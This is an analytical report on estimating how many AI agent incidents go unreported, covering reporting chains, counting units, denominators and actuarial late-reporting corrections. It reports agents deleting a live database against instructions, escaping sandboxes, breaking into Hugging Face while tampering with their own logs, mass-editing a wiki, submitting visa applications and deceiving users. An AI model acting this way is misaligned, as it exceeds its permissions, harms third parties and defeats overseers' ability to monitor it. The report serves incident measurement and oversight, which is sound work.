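# Estimating how many AI agent incidents go unreported

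## AI agent incidents and why public counts are incomplete

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, with little human direction. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and a log or transcript of the run lists what the agent did. Agents sometimes cause damage during a run. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a freeze on code changes and against repeated instructions.

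Such an event is an incident, meaning that an agent's action caused real harm or had unauthorized effects on a real party. If a permission check had blocked the Replit agent's command, the result would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused such harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), however, uses "incident" for both harm events and near misses, and reports that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

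Several organizations keep public lists of AI incidents, but the length of a list is not a measure of danger because it leaves out exposure, the amount of agent activity in which an incident could occur. Fifty incidents would be alarming in 100,000 runs but might not be in 100 million. Analysts can count exposure in runs, hours, users or organizations. The base rate is the number of incidents of a defined kind per unit of exposure.

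An insurer covering a company's use of agents needs the base rate to set a premium, because the expected cost of claims is the expected number of incidents times the average cost of each. Forecasters need it to tell whether incidents are increasing because agents behave worse or only because people run more of them. A regulator needs it to see whether incidents per run fell after requiring a safeguard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* lists insurance pricing and the evaluation of safety measures among the uses of incident data, and a count of incidents alone is nearly useless for either.

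### From event to public record

An incident reaches a public list only if someone notices it, someone who noticed it discloses it, and the disclosure ends up where the list's compilers can find it. Each step loses some incidents, so the expected length of the list is a product:

expected public count = exposure × base rate × detection probability × reporting probability × chance of publication

The detection probability is the chance that someone notices an incident. The reporting probability is the chance that a noticed incident is disclosed, and the last factor is the chance that a disclosed incident enters the public record.

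Suppose agents complete 1,000,000 runs and one run in 10,000 produces an incident, for a total of 100 incidents. With a detection probability of 0.5, people notice 50 of them. With a reporting probability of 0.2, they report 10 of those 50, and with a publication probability of 0.5, five of the 10 become public. The other 95 incidents are the hidden count.

Estimating the number of real incidents from the public count is difficult without knowing the three probabilities. If they are known, dividing the five public incidents by the product of the probabilities, 0.05, gives the 100 real ones. But if the reporting probability were 0.02 and everything else stayed the same, five public incidents would imply 1,000 real ones, and a base rate ten times as high. Trends in the public count can also mislead. If better monitoring raised the detection probability from 0.5 to 1, the public count would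 double to ten even though agents behaved exactly as before.

Counts also vary by chance. If incidents occur independently, a list with an expected length of five will have between one and ten entries about 98 percent of the time.

The three probabilities also average over very different incidents. If 10 of the 100 incidents are severe and each has a 30 percent chance of becoming public, while each of the 90 mild ones has a chance of about 2 percent, the expected public record contains three severe incidents and about two mild ones. A reader relying on that record would conclude that most agent incidents are severe, even though 90 percent are mild.

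### How the public records fill up

The oldest method in the field is to collect press stories. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue whose human editors group reports about the same event under one numbered entry. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, AI had nothing like American aviation's compulsory reporting when the project began, so the founders used events notorious enough to be covered by the popular or research press. A research assistant followed links from two earlier collections and read the promising results in the first three pages of Google searches. According to the same page, readers should treat the contents as representative only of "public incidents". In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported that the collection had more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000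 third-party reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. The entries cover all kinds of AI, including agents, and the editors' definition of an incident includes near harm as well as harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated news, and write the descriptions. The document gives the daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another, and says the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens.

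By mid-September 2026 the OECD had counted about 17,048 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's numbering. Much of that gap must come from the OECD's method. One September entry describes a study in which agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand, which harmed nobody. The system also attaches articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is liable to be counted as a new event. The monitor can therefore overcount events that get a lot of press coverage while missing any that newspapers never hear about.

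Two newer lists cover only AI agents. One is the Agent Incident Registry, compiled by Kumar and colleagues, which holds 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates. They separated realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Only 184 of the 487 records involve realized harm. Most of the rest are vulnerabilities that researchers found and reported, or attacks they staged. The paper concentrates on 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted. A single security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of these.

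Kumar and colleagues reject using the registry to estimate how common incidents are, because its counts depend on who publishes and they have no figure for exposure. They note that NASA's voluntary aviation safety reporting system carries the same warning about total frequency. They disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents. If anything, this makes their refusal to claim a rate more credible, since a frightening rate would help sell those products.

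METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps the shortest list. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The count was still 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, following the July 2026 breach described below. Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the long technical documents it publishes with each Claude release. Nearly half the list therefore depends on one company's disclosures, and a rival that published nothing would appear to have had no incidents. METR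 cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or detect.

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The best-documented agent incident so far shows how much detection depends on who happens to be looking. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion peaked between July 11 and 13.

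Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise and its analysts reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible and had informed the police, but it did not know which model was involved or whose it was.

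Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes OpenAI's side of the incident, drawing on the company's later technical report. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. The next day, staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on July 21. The activity leading up to the breach dated back to May, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its first announcement was more flattering to the company, saying that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That may be strictly true, but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Outsiders cannot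 know whether the alert would have led OpenAI to trace the activity to its own agents without that disclosure.

Other cases then surfaced. OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and found that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other evaluations. An AI Incident Database entry dated July 26 draws on a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about unsanctioned behavior in its own cyber tests. Anthropic searched its transcripts, and the database's *AI agent systems* page lists, under July 30, a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromised a real company's production systems during an evaluation. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had also identified incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September,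 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a figure that depends heavily on what counts as an incident.

Some of this burst may reflect a sudden decline in how agents behaved that summer. But the laboratories also became much more likely to detect incidents once they had a reason to look, and a public count does not show how much each contributed.

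In a second OpenAI case, agents made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Outside researchers made this public in September, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* relays a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks. Fortune (2026) adds that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the site by people or entities with ties to OpenAI addresses, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If they were right, OpenAI had detected the incident but not reported it, so the failure came at a different stage than in the first case.

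### Why incidents stay hidden

Often nobody is monitoring an agent when an incident happens. The UK institute had no purpose-built monitoring to follow its evaluation in real time, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, even though its job is to test dangerous models. An ordinary business that has given an agent access to its email is unlikely to do better, and if it keeps no logs, it can't check afterwards what the agent did.

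Agents can also make themselves harder to catch. In 25 of METR's 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in that set where an agent effectively erased evidence from its logs, and judged that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But according to Forlini, agents in the Hugging Face breach put considerable effort into tampering with the records of their own actions, which makes METR's finding less reassuring.

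People may notice damage without realizing that an AI agent caused it. Hugging Face recognized an automated attacker from thousands of rapid actions across short-lived computing environments. But a single deleted folder or odd payment looks like a colleague's mistake or an ordinary hacker's work, and will be recorded that way.

Developers can also fail to recognize an event as an incident. OpenAI said it had not spoken about the wiki because it had long treated model misbehavior as a research matter, to be written up in technical publications, and considered this case similar to ones it had already shared (Engadget prints the full explanation). It added that no clear standard existed for reporting such events. This argument is convenient for OpenAI but largely correct. The law did not settle the matter either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California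 officials placed even the Hugging Face breach below the state's threshold for mandatory reports.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI's experience supports this. After it admitted the breach, fifteen attorneys general instructed it to preserve all related materials as evidence (Gravestein, 2026), and Reuters reports that it kept the wiki to itself while under pressure over the breach. Less prominent firms have the same fear of lawsuits and lost customers, and outside researchers are much less likely to expose them.

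Even a disclosed incident may never reach a public list. A company can report it to a regulator in confidence, and Arnold and Llerena point to state laws that restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. If a small firm posts a notice and no journalist reports on it, the AI Incident Database's editors and the OECD's software are unlikely to find it. Compilers also discard some leads. Kumar and colleagues set aside 52 for which they could not retrieve a supporting source, and left them out of every statistic.

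## Defining the event, the unit of counting and the denominator

To estimate a base rate, an analyst has to decide what counts as an incident, what to divide the count by, and which period both numbers cover. On two consecutive days in September 2026, the news site Axios published counts of misbehaving agents that differed by a factor of about a thousand. Different definitions could explain most of that gap.

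The lower count covered only OpenAI. Reuters cited a person briefed on the matter as saying that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by the middle of the month, as relayed in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). The next day's figure, which Mills reported as tens of thousands of incidents, also covered Anthropic and cases that security researchers were investigating.

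In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). On September 25 it said it had identified 53 instances in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. By September 26 it had warned more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The totals for one company's agents within about ten days were therefore six, two dozen, 53 and more than 100, and all four could be correct.

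### How two dozen could become tens of thousands

The larger Axios figure has a very low severity threshold (the least serious event that a count includes), covering any step that outside evaluators "would consider problematic". Mills lists website hijacking and escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments), but also agents prompting themselves or trying to get around monitors. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm.

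Some of them also came from tests resembling red-teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs, but Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible to solve without escaping. Companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even low percentages produce large totals. At 1.5 percent, 200,000 such runs would yield 3,000 escape attempts without affecting anyone outside the laboratory. The percentage is a poor guide to ordinary use, where most tasks don't require an escape.

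Nobody has published a breakdown of the tens of thousands of episodes, but invented proportions show how easily the two counts could be compatible. If half of 30,000 episodes were OpenAI's, that would leave 15,000. If 80 percent of those came from deliberate provocation, 3,000 would remain. If half of these attempts failed, 1,500 would remain, and if only a tenth of the successful ones affected a real outside party, 150 would remain. Grouping related runs into incidents of six runs each would give 25. Together these steps reduce the total by a factor of 1,200, although none removes more than nine-tenths of the cases.

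OpenAI's lower count may have been incomplete. Its review was still under way, and the true proportions could leave several hundred serious incidents rather than 25. We can't tell from the two published totals whether OpenAI missed incidents, because the totals measure different things.

Excluding all tests would be a poor way to correct the larger figure. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that in the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, the companies were testing models with relaxed safeguards, but the models broke into real systems. A count restricted to ordinary use would omit the Hugging Face breach. An analyst should therefore record where a run took place separately from its effects on others, and also note whether someone was provoking the agent.

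Each incident record also needs a separate field for severity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes hazards (dangerous conditions in a system), situations (hazards exposed to an outside environment), near misses and harm events. If a test environment is accidentally connected to the internet but the agent never uses the connection, that is a situation. Reporting a separate total for each level lets readers choose their own threshold, which they can't do with a single combined total.

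Companies already apply their own thresholds. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that when OpenAI began notifying outsiders, it started with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired an online service or otherwise harmed a third party's site. Its published categories range from the use of exposed credentials down to "agent spam", which are posts on other people's sites that someone may have to clean up. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four additional incidents it disclosed in October "critical", so a count of that batch would be four or two depending on the threshold.

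### One incident or twenty

People who agree on what is harmful can still disagree about how many times it happened. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

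Counting harmful actions gives 20 incidents here. Counting episodes might give two, one for each month, and counting affected organizations gives one. Requiring proven damage gives none, although the applications clearly meet the broader standard of an unauthorized effect on a real party. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) avoids the choice by sorting events into four kinds of behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The White House responded by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose "incidents", but its statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, does not define the word.

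Compilers need written rules for merging and splitting records to keep a count consistent. Kumar and colleagues looked for candidates that shared an identifier, source, quotation, or vendor and date, or that had similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. This reduced 602 candidates to 487 records, a 19 percent drop. They also record a campaign once, however many victims it has. One case, in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, counts the same as a case with one victim. If researchers disclose a vulnerability and attackers later exploit it, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises its own question of realized harm.

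These rules combine two different operations. Compilers should always merge several reports of the same event, because counting it more than once is an error. Whether they should also group separate events that share a cause depends on who will use the result. An engineer fixing the visa problem needs to know that there was one underlying fault, but an official estimating how much staff time false applications waste needs the count of 20. It is safest to store the smallest unit available, usually the run, and label it with the wider event it belongs to. Anyone can then count by run or by event, which is impossible if the compiler has kept only the groups.

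The rate of break-ins by Anthropic's models depends on whether the unit is an incident or a run. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) counts three incidents at three organizations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents from a larger search. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 0.8 per 100 million. If the other three incidents took one run each, there were seven harmful runs, or about 1.5 per 100 million.

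### Choosing the denominator

The 481 million transcripts are a rare published exposure figure, but probably the wrong denominator for judging how dangerous these agents were. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration connected it anyway. Runs with no route to an outside system could not have produced this kind of incident. If the partner's evaluations had accounted for 100,000 of the transcripts (an invented number), seven harmful runs would mean a rate of 7 per 100,000, nearly 5,000 times the rate across all 481 million.

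The unit of exposure also matters. Suppose a vendor's agents cause 10 incidents in one quarter and 20 in the next. The number of runs stays at 100,000, but customers assign longer tasks, so agent-hours rise from 10,000 to 50,000 and actions from 2 million to 20 million. The number of customer organizations grows from 50 to 100, and the number of deployments (separate installations of an agent for some purpose) from 200 to 800.

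| Incidents per | First quarter | Second quarter | Change | What the denominator hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 1 | 2 | doubles | how long each run lasts |
| 100 organizations | 20 | 20 | none | how heavily each one uses agents |
| 100 deployments | 5 | 2.5 | halves | how busy each deployment is |
| 10,000 agent-hours | 10 | 4 | falls 60% | how much an agent does in an hour |
| 1 million actions | 5 | 1 | falls 80% | how dangerous each action is |

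The vendor could advertise an 80 percent improvement while a critic reported that the danger had doubled, and both would be calculating correctly. Of the possible denominators, the number of actions comes closest to measuring opportunities for harm, but it counts reading a file the same as deleting a database, and it makes an agent look safer if it takes more steps to do the same work. Hours have a similar defect because a faster agent does more in each hour. The number of organizations works for an insurer that sells one policy per company, as long as the insurer also knows each company's size.

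For most other purposes, runs are the best starting point because each has a log that someone can check. The analyst should then report rates separately for short and long runs and for agents with different permissions. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one run. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board, which could count as one run or hundreds. It is simpler to treat all the agents launched for one task as a single run, but then a very large operation counts the same as one agent editing a spreadsheet.

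Published exposure data are mostly too crude for any of these calculations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse passed four million users soon after its September release. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. But a downloaded tool may never run, and a user may start one task a month or a hundred a day. If we guess that each of four million users starts between 1 and 100 runs a month, the total is between 4 million and 400 million runs, and the incident rate per run varies a hundredfold depending on the guess.

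### Writing the question down

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a format for settling these choices in advance, called SORT for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. It produces questions of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, the risk event is the harm to be counted, and the timeframe is the period of observation. The subject and opportunity together define the denominator.

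They then separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how likely people are to observe and report incidents, how much exposure there is, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. The first combines the detection, reporting and publication probabilities of the chain equation. For harm and exposure, they prefer direct measurement, then estimates assembled from partial sources, then expert judgment. They give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The two September counts differ by more than that, so an analyst who treated them as a range for one quantity could not give an estimate under this rule.

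Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns chatbots rather than agents. They ask how many conversations per calendar year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged such behavior or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms because a few described whole platforms rather than individual cases. Using company and survey data, they estimated that harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which US users sought such support tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent, even though the number of database entries grew sixfold.

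The fall should be treated with some caution because it comes mostly from OpenAI's own test results. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by a failure rate, which they derived from OpenAI's published tests on "challenging" conversations and applied to every company's chatbots. They also rightly argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because a constant reporting bias cancels out between two periods. But this is little help with agents in 2026, since laboratories began searching much harder for incidents in July.

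The format is still useful for agents. A bad question would be "How many times did AI agents go rogue in 2026?" It has no denominator, "rogue" could mean anything from a failed sandbox escape to the Hugging Face breach, and a reader can't tell whether tests count. A much better version is:

*Among runs of coding agents at companies other than AI developers that had permission to change live data, how many deleted or altered data without authorization, so that someone had to restore or rebuild it, per calendar quarter?*

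The Replit database deletion would count once if it happened in a single run, however many destructive commands the agent issued. Blocked deletions would count separately as near misses. The denominator is the number of runs in which the agent had the relevant permission. A company could get most of the data for these counts from its access settings, agent logs and repair records, without having to decide what the agent intended.

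The question excludes the visa applications, the wiki edits and the Hugging Face breach, which need separate questions. A very specific question may match almost no recorded cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest checking for partial matches, which are incidents that meet some but not all of the conditions. If these greatly outnumber the full matches, the question is probably too narrow, and the analyst could widen it from coding agents to all agents with access to live data.

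A rate per calendar quarter also needs a rule for dating incidents. Anthropic's model submitted its visa applications in May and August, the company discovered the episode in late September, and the State Department heard about it on October 8. Kumar and colleagues date their records by disclosure. Under that rule, all 20 applications would fall in the fourth quarter, and the analyst would divide them by that quarter's exposure even though none of them occurred in it. The analyst should instead use the quarter in which the run took place. However, anyone using that rule to calculate a third-quarter rate in early September would have missed the 19 applications submitted in August, because Anthropic had not yet found them.

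## Correcting for incidents discovered late

The visa applications were one of several agent incidents in 2026 that became known months after they happened. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company missed the case when it searched its logs in July, and staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The public learned of it on September 9.

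| Incident in 2026 | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed | First action to first disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 | over 7 months |
| Three break-ins by other Claude models | April onward | July 24 | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Wiki edits by OpenAI's agents | mid-May onward | weeks before disclosure | early September | nearly 4 months |
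| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | May and August | late September | October 8, to the State Department | 4 to 5 months |
| Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | by July 16 (Hugging Face), July 20 (OpenAI) | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | 5 days |
| Unsanctioned actions in a UK government test | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 | 10 days |

In the two fastest cases, security monitoring detected the activity within days. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The institute published its findings a week later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The slower cases were discovered only when someone looked for them. Two outside researchers found the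 wiki edits by searching the open web, as Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*.

Choosing a discovery date takes some judgment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. A database should therefore store both the date of the first signal and the date someone understood it. The correction described below needs only the dates of occurrence and disclosure, but the other two help show whether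 slow detection or slow reporting caused the delay.

### Why recent months look safer

Some incidents that are unreported today will be reported later, and others never will be. Insurers regularly deal with late reports. At the end of a year, some customers have had accidents but not yet filed claims, and the insurer has to set money aside for them. Actuaries call these claims "incurred but not reported" and estimate their number from how late past claims arrived.

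The most recent months in any incident database are the least complete, because their incidents have had the least time to become public. Suppose agents cause 30 incidents every month, and a third become public within a month, another third within three months and the rest within a year. A chart of known incidents by month of occurrence would always show a decline over the most recent months, even though the true number was constant.

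Statisticians call such data right-truncated, meaning they stop at a certain date and omit anything that surfaced later. Kumar and colleagues use the term for their 2026 figures, which stop at September 5. Anthropic disclosed the January break-in four days later. A count of the registry by date of occurrence would still have been one incident short for January, more than seven months after the month ended.

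The delays in the table are also a biased sample. By early December, a July incident that took five days or four months to surface could be in the table, but one that takes six months would still be missing. The average delay among known incidents is therefore shorter than the true average, especially for recent incidents.

### Completing the triangle

The chain-ladder method, insurers' standard correction, avoids this bias by comparing incidents only at ages they have all reached. The analyst makes a table with a row for each quarter of occurrence and a column for each length of delay. Each cell holds the number of that quarter's incidents disclosed within that delay. Older quarters have longer rows, so the known figures form a triangle.

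All the numbers in this example are invented. It is the end of the fourth quarter, and the bold figures are estimates that the method will fill in.

| Quarter of occurrence | Disclosed in the same quarter | By one quarter later | By two quarters later | By three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Second | 13 | 27 | 35 | **42** |
| Third | 16 | 32 | **40** | **48** |
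| Fourth | 16 | **32** | **40** | **48** |

A development factor measures how much the count typically grows from one column to the next. To compute it, the analyst adds up the known figures in the later column and divides by the sum for the same quarters in the earlier column:

- from the same quarter to one quarter later: (21 + 27 + 32) ÷ (11 + 13 + 16) = 2
- from one quarter later to two: (25 + 35) ÷ (21 + 27) = 1.25
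- from two quarters later to three: 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2

The method then multiplies each row's latest known figure by the factors for the columns that row has not reached. This gives 16 × 2 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 48 for the fourth quarter and 32 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 48 for the third. The database holds 113 incidents, and the method projects an eventual total of 168, with 55 yet to be added.

The correction changes the trend as well as the total. The recorded counts of 30, 35, 32 and 16 halve in the last quarter, while the corrected counts of 30, 42, 48 and 48 rise and then level off. If agents completed 1 million runs in the third quarter and 1.5 million in the fourth, the corrected base rate fell by a third, from 48 to 32 incidents per million runs, while the uncorrected rate fell by two-thirds.

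The estimate for the newest quarter is always the least reliable. It multiplies 16 incidents by three, so one disclosure more or less changes it by three. Chance variation in that count alone makes any eventual total between about 27 and 78 plausible, before allowing for errors in the factors. If no incidents from the quarter had surfaced yet, the method would estimate zero, whatever the factor.

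Since serious agent incidents are rare, that last problem will come up often. Actuaries deal with it through the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which starts from an expected total and applies the delay pattern only to the part still outstanding:

estimated total = incidents disclosed so far + expected total × share normally still undisclosed

If 16 incidents have been disclosed so far, exposure and the base rate from older quarters suggest a total of 45, and two-thirds normally remain undisclosed at this stage, the estimate is 16 + 30 = 46. With no disclosures yet, it would be 30, which is more sensible than zero. However, the newest estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old base rate still holds, which is often what the analyst wants to test.

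The example also assumes that no incident surfaces more than three quarters late. Actuaries usually add a final "tail" factor for very late claims, based on older data or judgment. Agent incidents have so little history that this factor would be mostly guesswork.

Epidemiologists make an equivalent correction, called nowcasting, because a case can take days or weeks to reach the official count after a person falls ill. They estimate the share of cases normally reported within a given delay, then divide the recent count by that share. In the example above, a third of incidents surface in the quarter they occur, so dividing 16 by one-third again gives 48. Health agencies used such corrections for AIDS in the 1980s and for Covid-19. They had the advantage of thousands of cases from which to estimate the delays.

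### When companies search old logs all at once

The chain-ladder method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. A mass review of old logs breaks that assumption because it uncovers incidents of every age at once.

Suppose there were really 224 incidents for the invented database to record, and ordinary discovery would eventually reveal the 168 estimated above. In the fourth quarter, companies search all their logs and disclose every incident they find, including those that would never have surfaced otherwise. If the search finds every incident, the correct adjustment is zero. But an analyst who applied the method mechanically would get the figures in the last column.

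| Quarter of occurrence | Real incidents | Estimate without the review | Estimate after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 56 | 42 | 90 |
| Third | 64 | 48 | 173 |
| Fourth | 64 | 48 | 484 |

The review makes the incident counts for old quarters appear to have grown greatly with age, which raises the three development factors to 2.8, about 1.7 and 1.6. The method then applies all that growth to the fourth quarter, even though its incidents are already fully known, so a constant rate of 64 incidents a quarter looks like a sharp rise.

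The analyst can detect this by grouping the data by calendar quarter of disclosure. Figures from the same calendar quarter lie along a diagonal of the triangle, so a review shows up as a jump along one diagonal. Growth from the first column to the second was 1.9-fold for the first quarter's incidents, 2.1-fold for the second's, and 4-fold for the third's. Growth from the second column to the third rose from 1.2-fold for the first quarter's incidents to 2.1-fold for the second's. Both jumps come from disclosures in the fourth quarter, when the review took place.

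The analyst can also check the method by forecasting each quarter's disclosures before they arrive. Using data up to the end of the third quarter, the method predicts that about 21 more incidents from the second and third quarters will surface in the fourth. Without the review, 24 surface, which is close enough to the forecast, but with it 77 surface, and the analyst should stop trusting the factors.

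Removing the unusual diagonal from the factors fixes only part of the problem, because the old factors would still triple the 64 incidents already known for the fourth quarter, to 192. The analyst needs to keep the incidents found by the review out of the triangle entirely and add them back at the end, without double-counting any that routine discovery would have revealed later. To make this possible, each record must include how the incident was discovered.

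Reviews also tend to change later monitoring. Anthropic has added more thorough monitoring since its incidents, and AISI is starting to monitor evaluations as they run. If better monitoring revealed 32 of a quarter's 48 incidents immediately instead of 16, the old factors would predict a total of 96. The analyst would have to start a new triangle and wait several quarters for it to fill.

The real disclosures of 2026 resemble the artificial review. The incidents in the table of delays began between January and July, and all became public between July 16 and October 8. Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement and in response to it. On August 5, Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*), and on September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI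 discloses six new safety incidents*). These dates reflect when companies searched and decided to publish, so they provide very little information about how long an incident normally takes to surface.

The burst may also last a long time. Anthropic's first search missed one break-in that surfaced in August, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed. Two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI was still trying to determine the full extent of its agents' activity, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Mills reports that many of the tens of thousands of episodes under investigation were not yet public. If companies release them in batches, each batch will distort another diagonal.

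Some disclosures can't go into a triangle because they don't say when the incident happened. OpenAI declined to say when its agents had posted the 53 ChatGPT images, Seetharaman and colleagues report, so nobody outside the company can assign them to a quarter. Leaving out undated incidents makes every total too low, and it distorts the delay pattern if old incidents are more likely to lack dates.

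The chain-ladder method cannot yet give a credible correction for incidents at the big AI developers. It could become useful after a year or two of steady disclosure. Until then, the safest course is to publish counts by the quarter in which incidents occurred, mark recent quarters as incomplete, and revise the counts as more incidents surface.

### Incidents that never surface

Even with perfect data, a triangle corrects only for incidents that eventually become public. Insurers can mostly accept this limitation because a customer who wants compensation has to file a claim, but victims of an agent incident may not know they have anything to report. In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins that affected three organizations. It had reached two of them by then, and says neither had detected the activity.

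Without the search that OpenAI's announcement prompted, those break-ins might never have been discovered. A triangle of similar break-ins by Claude models, drawn up in June from public disclosures, would have been empty and projected none, although at least two had already happened. Delay can also make an incident impossible to discover. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days, an incident that a search could have found on day 89 may be lost for good on day 91.

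In the invented example, ordinary discovery would eventually reveal 168 incidents and leave 56 hidden. The dates of the 168 contain no information about the other 56, so the triangle would be the same if 5,600 were hidden.

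## Searching and sampling agent logs

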